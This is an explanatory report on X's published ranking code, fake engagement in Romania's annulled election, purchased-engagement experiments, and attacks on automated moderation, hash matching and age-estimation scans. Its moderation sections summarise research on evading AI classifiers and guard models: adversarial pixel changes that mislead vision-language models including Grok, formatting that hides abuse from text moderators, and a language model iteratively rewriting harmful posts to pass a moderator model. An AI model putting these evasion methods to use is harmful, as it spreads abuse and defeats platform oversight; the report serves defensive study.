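X's 2023 formula, like its new system, scored posts using predicted probabilities. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, therefore overstated the change when he told Engadget that the old system calculated scores from actual numbers of likes and shares. The larger change is in what the model uses to make its predictions. X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every input that a programmer designed to capture what makes a post relevant.

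X released a much larger package on 15 May 2026. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, counted 187 changed files and more than 18,000 added lines. The most useful addition for researchers was a small trained version of the model, about 3 GB, with a program that runs both retrieval and ranking. X also added code for placing ads, new sources of candidate posts, and a service called Grox that detects spam, categorizes posts and helps enforce the platform's rules.

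Researchers had called the January release inadequate. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University described the code as "redacted" and said nobody could really use it for an audit. X had removed the weights "for security reasons", although some had been public in 2023. Lazzaroni complained that X had published the code but not the model needed to run it. The small model X released in May partly addresses his complaint, but it is not the one that ranks posts on X.

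Outsiders can see from the published material which actions the model predicts, which filters remove posts, and how the program combines the probabilities. They can also give the small model invented user histories and watch how its predictions change. But X's notes include the scoring formula without its weights, and the list of additions in May does not include training data. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

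Bekavac and Mayer audited the older code by tracing each decision in the finished feed back to whatever produced it. They found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not published, such as a model or a list of labels. For example, the program lowers the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its original value, but only if X uses the default settings. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer used. A researcher who found a reputation formula in such code could easily and wrongly conclude that it still affected the feed.

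These releases don't show whether coordinated blocks still reduce a target's reach. Predicted blocks and reports still count against a post, so the old weakness could remain in a new form. X could also have removed it by discarding suspicious blocks before training. Testing this from the code would require the training data and the full model. Researchers can also study the feed without the code. A Stanford-led team did so for a different question and found that X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). A similar experiment on blocks would need a volunteer willing to risk losing readers, and a way to separate the effect of the blocks from normal changes in reach.

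### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) found that engagement on both services had jumped before the vote. On 28 November, the non-profit Democracy Reporting International (DRI) flagged 47 suspicious TikTok accounts. TikTok removed 41 of them, and later 42 of another 48, according to DRI's *Skirting the Rules*.

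The Romanian authorities then declassified intelligence documents that alleged likely state-backed cyberattacks and covert, paid campaigns on social media. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reported that, according to the documents, more than 20,000 TikTok accounts had helped promote Georgescu, and about 800 of them dated from as early as 2016. Officials also complained that Georgescu's campaign posts lacked the political labels other candidates had used, and that TikTok had not intervened. Prosecutors opened an investigation on 5 December.

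Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result 48 hours before the runoff planned for 8 December. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the court cited opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, as well as violations it attributed to "state actors". Other Romanian authorities named Russia.

In December, TikTok (2024) announced that it had banned 22,764 further accounts from one network. These accounts used invented identities to post comments about the election. A seller of fake engagement ran them, and TikTok did not know who had paid the seller. TikTok later put the whole network at 27,217 accounts, which had promoted both Georgescu and a far-right party, AUR. It also found much smaller networks. bne IntelliNews' *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania* lists one with 78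 accounts that promoted Georgescu and one with 12 that promoted a rival, Mircea Geoană.

A different statement by TikTok became public in February 2026 through a report by the US House Judiciary Committee, which was accusing the European Commission of pressing platforms to censor political speech. Dima (2026), in *Comisia Europeană*, reports that TikTok had told the Commission it found "no evidence" of a coordinated Russian campaign for Georgescu. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that the annulment was a domestic legal decision based on assessments by Romania's security institutions, whatever TikTok had concluded. The EU's proceedings against TikTok were still open at the time.

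TikTok's two statements are compatible because a network can be fake without being Russian. TikTok never identified the customer, so its failure to find evidence of Russian involvement does not rule it out. TikTok can examine what accounts do on its own service, but a customer who buys engagement from a seller may never have used that service.

### Fake comments, rankings and votes

TikTok itself reported fake engagement and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the fake engagement is hard to dispute. According to company figures cited by InfoRadar (2025), a site run by Romania's defence ministry, TikTok blocked about 4.4 million fake likes in Romania and removed another 616,548. It removed the largest network only after the first round of voting, but the timing of the removal does not show how much of the commenting happened before people voted.

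It is less clear whether the comments changed TikTok's ranking. VSquare reports that the 27,217 accounts had 70,800 followers between them, an average of 2.6 each, so they could hardly have spread a message by posting their own videos. However, if the ranking system counts comments as a sign of interest, thousands of them could lift another person's video into the feeds of people who have never heard of the accounts. This would explain why somebody paid for comments, but the buyer may just have wanted real viewers to read them.

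SpotMedia's *France* describes a report by the French authorities on several thousand coordinated accounts that artificially increased Georgescu's visibility. It is hard to know how visible he would have been without them. Real supporters also liked his videos, and Romanian and French descriptions of the campaign both mention influencers, whose followers are mostly real people. A rise in views after a burst of fake comments could come from the comments, the supporters or the influencers, or the buyers of the comments may have chosen videos that were already doing well. TikTok could get closer to an answer by recalculating old rankings without the fake interactions, but it would still have to estimate how many real likes a video received only because the fake ones had made it more visible.

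To find an effect on votes, researchers would also need to know who saw the additional videos and how those people would have voted otherwise. High engagement alone is weak evidence of such an effect. Romania held a new election in May 2025 and barred Georgescu from running. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found that suspicious TikTok accounts linked to George Simion, the AUR candidate, had about four times the average engagement of those linked to Nicușor Dan, who won with 53.8% of the vote. But Democracy Reporting International did not measure how much of the engagement was fake, and Simion might have done even worse without it.

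A court can reasonably annul an election over hidden and illegal campaigning before anyone has estimated how many votes the campaigning changed. The annulment therefore does not show that fake accounts decided the result, and the published evidence does not establish this either.

### Buying fake engagement to see what platforms remove

In Romania, nobody outside TikTok knew how much fake engagement there had been to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by buying fake engagement themselves, as the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia has done repeatedly since 2019. In its latest experiment, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*) registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political topics. They then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers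 from commercial sellers and monitored what the platforms removed.

The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, using 30,011 accounts that the researchers could identify. The report gives the cost as €252, but it gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so the exact price per interaction is uncertain. If the €252 covered only the ordinary posts, each interaction cost about a quarter of a cent.

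| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |

TikTok has two figures in the last column because the report's text and its table disagree.

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of fake engagement still online after four weeks fell from 83% to 43% on X and from 92% to 56% on YouTube. The average across all platforms has changed less. It was four in five in the first experiment, described in NATO StratCom COE's *How Social Media Companies are Failing to Combat Inauthentic Behaviour Online*, and nearly three in four in 2025.

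Deleting a fake account does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed almost all the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. If a platform's ranking system still counts that engagement, the buyer keeps most of the benefit after the accounts are gone.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured the removal of fake likes, which outsiders can see, rather than the posts' reach, so their experiment cannot show whether the ranking systems counted the likes. A platform could leave a fake like on display but ignore it when choosing posts, which would also keep the seller from learning that the account had been detected. A like that disappears after four weeks may already have helped the post spread, since most posts get their audience within days. The experiment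 also used small accounts and non-political posts, so it is risky to apply the percentages to an election, when platforms may watch more closely.

TikTok removed fake activity from posts that the researchers reported directly to the company, but left similar activity on other posts. It can apparently recognise at least some of this engagement when it checks, but its routine detection misses it. This is consistent with its response in Romania, where it removed most of the accounts that Democracy Reporting International had flagged.

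The researchers also tried to register accounts with a program. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube let the program complete registration without a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. X and Instagram required one, but the researchers could pay a service to solve it. Ready-made accounts cost 0.8 euro cents each on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 7.2 on TikTok. Buying 10,000 X accounts would therefore cost €130, far less than the $1,000 estimate based on the average price of a phone verification. The cheapest accounts may not last long, though, since X removed many accounts.

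The researchers spent €130 on advertising campaigns run from purchased accounts, which brought 206,234 views, and €121 on fake comments under the advertisements. Instagram's advertisements received more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered. X let through about a quarter of the order and YouTube about a fifth. TikTok blocked all of the comments, although it removed the fewest fake accounts.

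Sellers mostly took payment in cryptocurrency and mixed their customers' money together. The researchers made ten payments themselves but could reliably trace only four from end to end. An investigator who starts with a network of fake accounts, as TikTok did in Romania, has a harder job, because the seller stands between the accounts and whoever paid for them.

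## How harmful posts pass automated moderation, and harmless ones get blocked

Anyone who buys likes to promote prohibited material first has to get it past the moderation classifier, because likes don't help a post that the platform deletes. The classifier gives each post a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the platform's software treats the post as prohibited if the score reaches a threshold. The company can choose any threshold, but some harmless posts always score higher than some prohibited ones, so every useful threshold produces errors.

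### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day and one in a thousand breaks its rules, so one million are prohibited and 999 million are harmless. The results at three possible thresholds might be as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| Threshold | Prohibited posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | False negatives a day | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
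| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 9,990,000 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.1% | 200,000 | 999,000 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.01% | 500,000 | 99,900 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, but more than nine in ten of the posts it flags are harmless, because harmless posts far outnumber prohibited ones. At 0.95, five in six flagged posts are prohibited, but half of all prohibited posts stay up.

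A platform can also use two thresholds. If it deletes posts that score 0.95 or more and sends posts between 0.8 and 0.95 to reviewers, the reviewers receive about 1.2 million posts a day. With 15,000 reviewers, roughly as many as Meta has, each would have to check 80 posts a day. If they made no mistakes, the platform would miss 200,000 prohibited posts, the same as with a single threshold of 0.8, but it would wrongly delete a tenth as many harmless ones.

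An attacker can get a prohibited post past the classifier without making it look harmless. In this example, a score of 0.79 is enough, and no reviewer would see the post unless somebody reported it.

### Simple edits to images

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image edits that anyone can make with free software change the verdicts of three commercial services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. Each service takes an image and returns labels such as "violence", with some measure of confidence. The researchers tried seven edits, including blurring, random noise and colour changes, without tailoring them to any of the services. They sent about 600,000 queries in total.

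They compared the three services on 1,000 pornographic images. For each service, they counted only the images it had flagged before editing, which ranged from 912 for OpenAI to 985 for Google. An edit succeeded if the service then accepted the image.

Inverting the colours, as in a film negative, succeeded with 44% of the images on Amazon's service, 8% on OpenAI's and 6% on Google's. Two other colour changes never succeeded with more than about 4%. Scattering black and white specks over the image worked better, succeeding with 46% on Amazon's service, 32% on Google's and 30% on OpenAI's. For that test, the researchers required the edited image to score at least 0.6 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. They did not ask people how the images looked, so it is unclear how many of them a typical viewer would still want to look at.

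These edits probably work because classifiers learn mostly from ordinary photographs, in which skin never appears blue, while people recognise a body by its shape. Amazon's much worse result on inverted images suggests that a company can largely fix this weakness. A platform could also score both the upload and an inverted copy and keep the higher score, which would double the computing and probably add some false positives. Noise is harder to undo because the edited image no longer contains the pixels that the specks replaced.

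Alecci and colleagues ran larger tests on OpenAI's service alone, because it is free. Inversion succeeded with 35% of the images the service had flagged in UnsafeBench, a collection that includes sexual, violent and self-harm images, and the edits worked best on self-harm. In a collection of hateful memes, they got 21% of the flagged images past the service. This is weak evidence about hateful content, though, because OpenAI's documentation says the service checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm but checks only text for hate. It must therefore have flagged those memes for something else.

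### Images that people and models interpret differently

The edits in that study are visible. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead makes small, calculated changes to each pixel. The attack was tested mainly on vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. These models turn an image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the attack adjusts the pixels until that list resembles the one for a completely different image. In most tests, no colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

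Zhang and colleagues calculated changes to images using several public models as substitutes, and the altered images also misled commercial models. The basic technique dates from 2016.

In one test, researchers altered ten nude images that two commercial nudity detectors had flagged with average confidence above 98%. They made 100 versions, each calculated to resemble a harmless object, and neither detector flagged any of them. Three image-generating models had refused to turn the originals into cartoons, but they accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the model and the kind of object.

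Several tests involved Grok, the assistant X users ask to check whether a picture is real. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of eight well-documented events, including the first moon landing, and asked six models five times per event whether it was real. Grok 4.2 called the events fake in 39 of 40 answers, GPT 5.4 in 27 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. Grok also named Elon Musk as the subject of an altered news report about someone else's arrest for drug dealing.

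Zhang and colleagues also tested image editing with Grok. Users had generated millions of sexual deepfakes with it in late 2025, mostly of women, and X then tightened its rules for editing pictures of women. After that change, xAI's image model refused every request to undress the women in the researchers' AI-generated test pictures but accepted the same request for men. When the researchers altered the women's pictures so that the model would represent them more like pictures of men, it accepted 81 of 100 requests. The pictures it produced still showed the women. The researchers suspect that the decision to accept a request depends on the altered representation, while the image generator works from what is visible.

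These success rates do not apply to a random picture, because the researchers chose the images by hand and the 100 altered nudes came from only ten originals. Images with prominent text were harder to disguise and needed changes of up to 32 steps, which are easier to notice. A long answer can also expose the attack, for example when Grok recommends a pair of worn-out shoes and calls them Air Jordans. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply.

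### Text that people can still read

A text classifier usually receives the characters in a post but not how they look on the screen. Yang and colleagues exploited this by hiding short abusive sentences inside harmless reviews and using ordinary formatting to make the hidden words stand out to a reader.

The researchers first ran an online study to find out what people notice. In it, 120 people compared 108 ways of formatting the text, and another 250 tested the best 21. 92% of people recognised the harmful content in the format the researchers then used for single attempts. Ten moderation systems detected between 45% and 100% of the original sentences, depending on the system and the type of abuse, but at most 17% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's omni-moderation detected between 78% and 97% of the originals and below 3% of the disguised versions.

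The participants knew to look for harmful language, so an ordinary reader scrolling through a feed would probably notice less. In separate tests with only harmless text, people wrongly reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so the participants were not just guessing.

Formatting was only part of the reason the attack worked. Mixing the abusive words into a harmless review got about 70% of samples past Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, and formatting raised this to 99%. Changing the thresholds of Perspective and Microsoft's Azure service did not help much unless the researchers accepted far more errors on other text.

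A platform could render each post as it will appear on screen and give the image to a vision-language model. The user would control the words and formatting but not individual pixels, so the image attack described above would be difficult to use. This would take more computing than reading the text alone, and Yang and colleagues' results do not show how well it would work.

Spammers and gambling sites often disguise their posts by replacing words with others that sound similar, splitting up characters, or using coded expressions that their customers understand. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,002 such posts from Chinese social media, shopping and local-service platforms. All had escaped moderation until users reported them.

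The researchers gave groups of similar posts to a language model, which rewrote them and submitted them to a second model acting as the moderator. The first model revised its strategy based on the results, over twelve rounds. A rewritten post counted as a success only if the moderator accepted it and a language model judged that readers could still recognise the harmful meaning. The average success rate against seven general language models was 80.3%. It was 73% against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89% against GLM 5.1.

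The same seven models missed 38.4% of the posts without any rewriting, so the twelve rounds added about 42 percentage points. That baseline is high, but the researchers had deliberately collected posts that had already fooled a platform's moderation.

Three features of the test affect how to interpret the 80.3%. The moderator gave a reason for each decision, and the rewriting model used those reasons to improve, whereas a real platform tells a spammer much less. The result also depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, success fell from 73% to 40% with a smaller rewriting model and to 12% with GPT-5.5, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused, gave warnings or wrote acceptable text. Finally, people checked a sample of posts that had passed moderation. They found no harmful meaning in 16% of the posts the language model had labelled readable, but did find harmful meaning in 77%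 of those it had labelled unreadable. By that measure, the benchmark understates the attack more than it exaggerates it.

### Tests of a service and tests of a platform

These studies mostly measure single models, but moderation on a large platform involves much more. The platform can see how old an account is, whether a thousand other accounts have just posted the same picture, and how many readers have reported it. A commercial service that receives only the picture lacks this information, so its failure rate is not a measure of how many prohibited posts get through on Facebook or TikTok, whose internal classifiers these studies did not test.

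The results apply more directly to small platforms that rely on such a service as their main filter. An attacker can also test a post on a free service hundreds of times without risking an account on the target platform.

### Making harmless posts look prohibited

The same methods can produce false positives. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four open guard models, which check a user's request before another model answers it. They started with everyday photographs that a guard model had accepted and changed the pixels until the guard's internal representations of the photographs resembled those of prohibited images.

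The attacker in this scenario posts the altered photographs online and waits for other people to use them, so the attack has to work whatever text those people send with the picture. The attack succeeded 38% of the time when it aimed at one prohibited reference image and 85% of the time when it aimed at 100. When no colour value could change by more than 16 steps out of 255, the four guards rejected 76% to 86% of the photographs sent with realistic requests.

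Shi and colleagues could also choose which violation a photograph was flagged for, such as violent crime or sexual content, and succeeded with between 77% and 81% of the photographs. With a limit of 8 steps, compressing the photographs reduced the attack's success rate against one guard from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

Shi and colleagues studied blocked requests to AI services, but a similar attack could silence people on social media. An opponent of a protest movement could publish an attractive photograph of one of its marches, altered so that a classifier scores it as violent. If supporters shared it, the platform would remove their posts and might penalize their accounts, and nothing visible in the picture would explain why. A reviewer would probably restore the posts on appeal, but that may be too late if a post announced a march for the next day.

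An attacker could also alter posts so that they receive scores that send them to reviewers. In the earlier example, 240,000 altered photographs a day would lengthen the reviewers' queue by a fifth. Platforms such as Meta review the potentially most harmful posts first, so an attacker who can choose the label the classifier assigns could push these photographs ahead of real emergencies. Raising the score threshold for review would shorten the queue but let through more prohibited posts.

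Shi and colleagues needed full access to the guard they attacked, which is the main obstacle to using their method. Photographs built to fool one guard fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. A service that runs an unmodified open model is therefore exposed, but there is no evidence yet that an outsider could fool a large platform's secret classifier this way. Zhang and colleagues' images did transfer to secret models, perhaps partly because the team used several substitute models at once. An attack built against several guards might therefore transfer better too. For now, someone who wants a rival's post removed would probably find it easier to coordinate reports against it.

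### Matching files that are already known

A platform can recognise a prohibited image it has already identified without using a classifier. It usually keeps a list of fingerprints, called hashes, and compares the hash of each upload with the list (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2024). Ordinary cryptographic hashes are unsuitable because changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same.

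A simple perceptual hash might shrink a photograph to 16 × 16 grey squares and record a 1 for each square brighter than the median and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 256 bits preserve the rough pattern of light and dark and discard everything else. Software counts the bits that differ between two hashes and declares a match if the number is small enough.

PDQ, a hash that Facebook developed, also has 256 bits. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that compressing an image changed about 2 of these bits on average, resizing it 6, adding a watermark 26 and cropping it 83. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, as two strings of random bits would.

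Suppose the platform accepts up to 30 differing bits. It will recognise nearly every compressed or resized copy and most watermarked ones, but it will miss a typical cropped copy. Cropping shifts the rest of the picture into different squares, so many bits change even though a person would recognise the picture at once.

The platform could catch about half of the cropped copies by accepting up to 84 differing bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like independent coin tosses, about one unrelated pair in 50 million would also match. Because the platform has to compare each upload with the whole list, a list of a million prohibited images would falsely match about one harmless upload in 50.

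To catch rotated and mirrored copies, a platform can calculate extra hashes for the rotated and mirrored versions of each picture. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's hashes, found that this helps but would need substantially different thresholds to be effective. The extra hashes also give every upload more chances to match the wrong file.

Different photographs produce similar hashes more often than they would by chance, because many have similar compositions, such as a dark object in the middle of a pale background. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) describes an attempt to find duplicates in ImageNet, a standard research collection, by flagging similar hashes and then looking at the pictures. At two of the thresholds, 99% and 97% of the sampled matches were false. Real duplicates were rare in the collection, so even a low collision rate produced more false matches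 than real ones. The same problem arises in the threshold example, where prohibited posts are rare.

In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that they had found collisions in Apple's NeuralHash and in PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash for finding images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash gave some pairs of different, unaltered images exactly the same hash. For PhotoDNA, the researchers found near-collisions after calculating about 25,000 to 131,000 hashes, depending on the threshold. Since 25,000 images form about 300 million pairs, any one pair is very unlikely to collide. But a platform that compares a billion uploads a day with a million listed files makes a million billion comparisons, so some harmless images could still match a listed file by chance.

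Attackers can also create collisions deliberately. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) mathematically describes a function that gave the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The function uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so it ignores colour. It is also smooth enough for an attacker to calculate which changes to an image will move its hash in a chosen direction, either to disguise a prohibited image or to make a harmless one match the list.

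Newer hashes that rely on neural networks have the same problem. The Computational Privacy Group's *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust* describes a successful attack on a hash based on the model that won a Facebook image-matching competition.

A reviewer who compares the upload with the listed file can easily recognise a false match, but by then the platform may already have blocked an innocent person's account, and the review itself exposes that person's private picture to a stranger. The list of hashes also needs protection. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows that software can learn to reconstruct an approximate picture from its hash alone, including from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes. If a victim submits the hash of an intimate picture to stop it from spreading, someone who obtains that hash could therefore reconstruct a rough version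 of the picture.

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen these hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) suggests adding randomness to the bits. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a method that makes existing neural hashes harder to evade without retraining them. The method alters the pictures, in some cases visibly. It left the collision rate unchanged or near zero for most of the hashes tested, but did not fix one that already had a collision rate of 100%.

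### Adversarial training

A company can also try to make the classifier itself more robust. In adversarial training, software searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, and then adjusts the model to reduce the error on the changed image. The training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training images x with labels y, of

max loss(θ, x + δ, y), over every change δ of size at most ε.

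The search usually takes several steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with a ten-step search therefore takes about eleven times as much computation. The company does this extra work once for each version of the model, and checking an upload takes no more computation than before.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attack. The search may miss a change that a more patient attacker finds, and it covers only the kind and size of change that the company chose. A model trained to withstand changes of 8 steps per pixel may still fail on an inverted image, in which some values change by 255. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a model that resists 95% of attempts is a limited obstacle, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would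 have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Even the small loss of accuracy that usually comes with a more robust model matters at this scale. In the earlier example, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would flag another 999,000 harmless posts every day.

Training on old examples of evasion takes fewer resources but seems to give little protection. Jian and colleagues trained three small language models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform and repeated their attack. Its success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% on one model but rose slightly on the other two. The training was ordinary rather than adversarial, because the examples were not adapted to each model's weaknesses.

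### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, does give a guarantee. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote much, and an answer that is far enough ahead will remain the most common.

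For a classifier with two possible answers, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. R is called the certified radius. To measure the size of a change, one squares the change in every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

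Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.003 per value (1.16/√150,528), which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight steps. Covering all of those changes with the same p would require a σ of about 5.2. The noise would then be five times as large as the range from black to white, and the classifier could not recognise anything in the image.

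Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the platform has to classify 688 noisy copies of the image and get the same answer every time. With fewer copies, it could certify only a smaller radius.

Even a large radius would guarantee only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier misjudges the original image, smoothing may certify the mistake. The guarantee is also no use against cropping or inverted colours, which change an image by far more than the radius, and this version does not apply to rewritten text.

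### Several models and human reviewers

Fooling two different models is harder than fooling one. Suppose a platform receives a billion harmless posts a day and uses two classifiers that each catch 80% of prohibited posts and flag 0.1% of harmless ones, with independent mistakes. If the platform blocks every post that either classifier flags, it catches 96% of prohibited posts but blocks about two million harmless ones a day. If it blocks only posts that both flag, it blocks about 1,000 harmless posts a day but catches only 64% of prohibited ones. Real models learn from similar data and make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller.

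Jian and colleagues took posts rewritten to fool one of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested them on another of the three. Between 72% and 77% had fooled the original moderator, and between 49% and 55% also fooled the new one. Using both models would therefore have stopped some of the attacks, but as many as half could still have got through. An attacker who knew about both models could also have optimised the posts against the pair. Yang and colleagues' single best format worked on ten different systems without such optimisation.

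Requiring two models to agree should work better against wrongful blocking, since Shi and colleagues' altered photographs rarely fooled a second guard model. A platform could delete a post when both models flag it and send it to a human reviewer when only one does. This at least doubles the computing and adds to the reviewers' queue.

People can recognise many of the posts that fool models, but only if they see them. A successful evasion attack makes the model give a post a low score, so the post never enters the queue for human review. User reports can still identify these posts, and all the posts in EvoHarmBench were found this way. Reports work less well for posts that readers want, such as an advertisement for drugs in a group of people who buy them.

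Random checks of low-scoring posts find few prohibited ones. In the earlier example, 200,000 of the 998 million posts that score below 0.8 are prohibited, so a reviewer who checks 10,000 at random will find about two. Such checks are still useful for estimating how much the classifier misses. To limit the damage from missed posts, a platform could have someone review every post that reaches, say, 100,000 readers, whatever its score.

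Reviewers make mistakes too. If they judged 3% of harmless posts to be prohibited, as the volunteers in Yang and colleagues' tests did, they would remove about 27,000 harmless posts from the example's queue every day. Reviewing posts also exposes them to large amounts of violent and sexual material, which gives a company another reason to keep the queue short.

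## Face scans that estimate a user's age

A wrong age estimate can shut an adult out of a service or let a child use it for years, whereas a moderation classifier's error usually affects one post. Many platforms used to ask new users for a date of birth and accept the answer, but two recent laws have pushed them towards verifying users' ages.

The UK's Online Safety Act has required "robust" age checks for adult content since July 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification*. Since December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million, according to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*. Children and parents face no penalty.

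A platform can ask for an identity document, but many teenagers have none. A face scan needs only a camera.

### From a face to a number

An age-estimation model relies on visible features that correlated with age in its training photographs. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives skin texture and bone structure as examples. The model can estimate age without identifying the person, so the vendor can delete the image immediately afterwards. More training cannot remove all the error, because people born on the same day can look years apart in age.

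The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average difference between the estimated age and the true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. A model that estimates 13 for a 16-year-old and 19 for an 18-year-old is wrong by three years and one year, so its mean absolute error is two years.

NIST runs the largest public test of age-estimation algorithms. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about 11 million photographs from US visa, immigration, border and arrest records. On the visa photographs, the best mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. In an August 2025 update, errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on photographs taken in immigration offices. Errors were often larger on webcam pictures from border crossings. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British vendor, had an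 error of 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 on the webcam pictures. A teenager's selfie is probably more like a webcam picture than an office photograph.

### Why a legal limit needs a safety margin

Suppose a platform admits people aged 16 or over and its model has a mean absolute error of 2.4 years. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is 2.4 × √(π/2), or about three years. The platform would then admit these shares of people on their birthdays:

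| True age | Admitted if the estimate must be at least 16 | Admitted if the estimate must be at least 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16% | 2% |
| 14 | 25% | 5% |
| 15 | 37% | 9% |
| 16 | 50% | 16% |
| 18 | 75% | 37% |
| 20 | 91% | 63% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 98% |

Without a margin, more than a third of 15-year-olds get in and half of people who have just turned 16 are turned away. A three-year margin stops most children but also most people who have just become eligible. The platform therefore needs a second method for anyone near the limit. For a limit of 18, the Australian trial suggests accepting people who look 21 or older, rejecting those who look under 15, and asking everyone in between for other evidence.

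The systems in that trial accepted more children than the example predicts. The trial covered 13 vendors and about 28,000 face scans, mostly of school students. The following results cover six vendors, after the trial left out two for consistently poor performance. At a limit of 16 with no margin, the systems accepted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. They rejected 14% of 16-year-olds, although the report's text gives 8.5%. A model that overestimated ages as often as it underestimated them would accept fewer than half of 15-year-olds, so these systems must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages.

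The trial recommends setting the threshold at 19 or above for a limit of 16, but its reasoning is poor. It chose 19 because that was the lowest true age from which the systems accepted at least 95% of eligible people. That acceptance rate reflects wrongful rejections, which a higher threshold would increase. The number of children the systems wrongly accepted is a much better reason to set the threshold above the limit.

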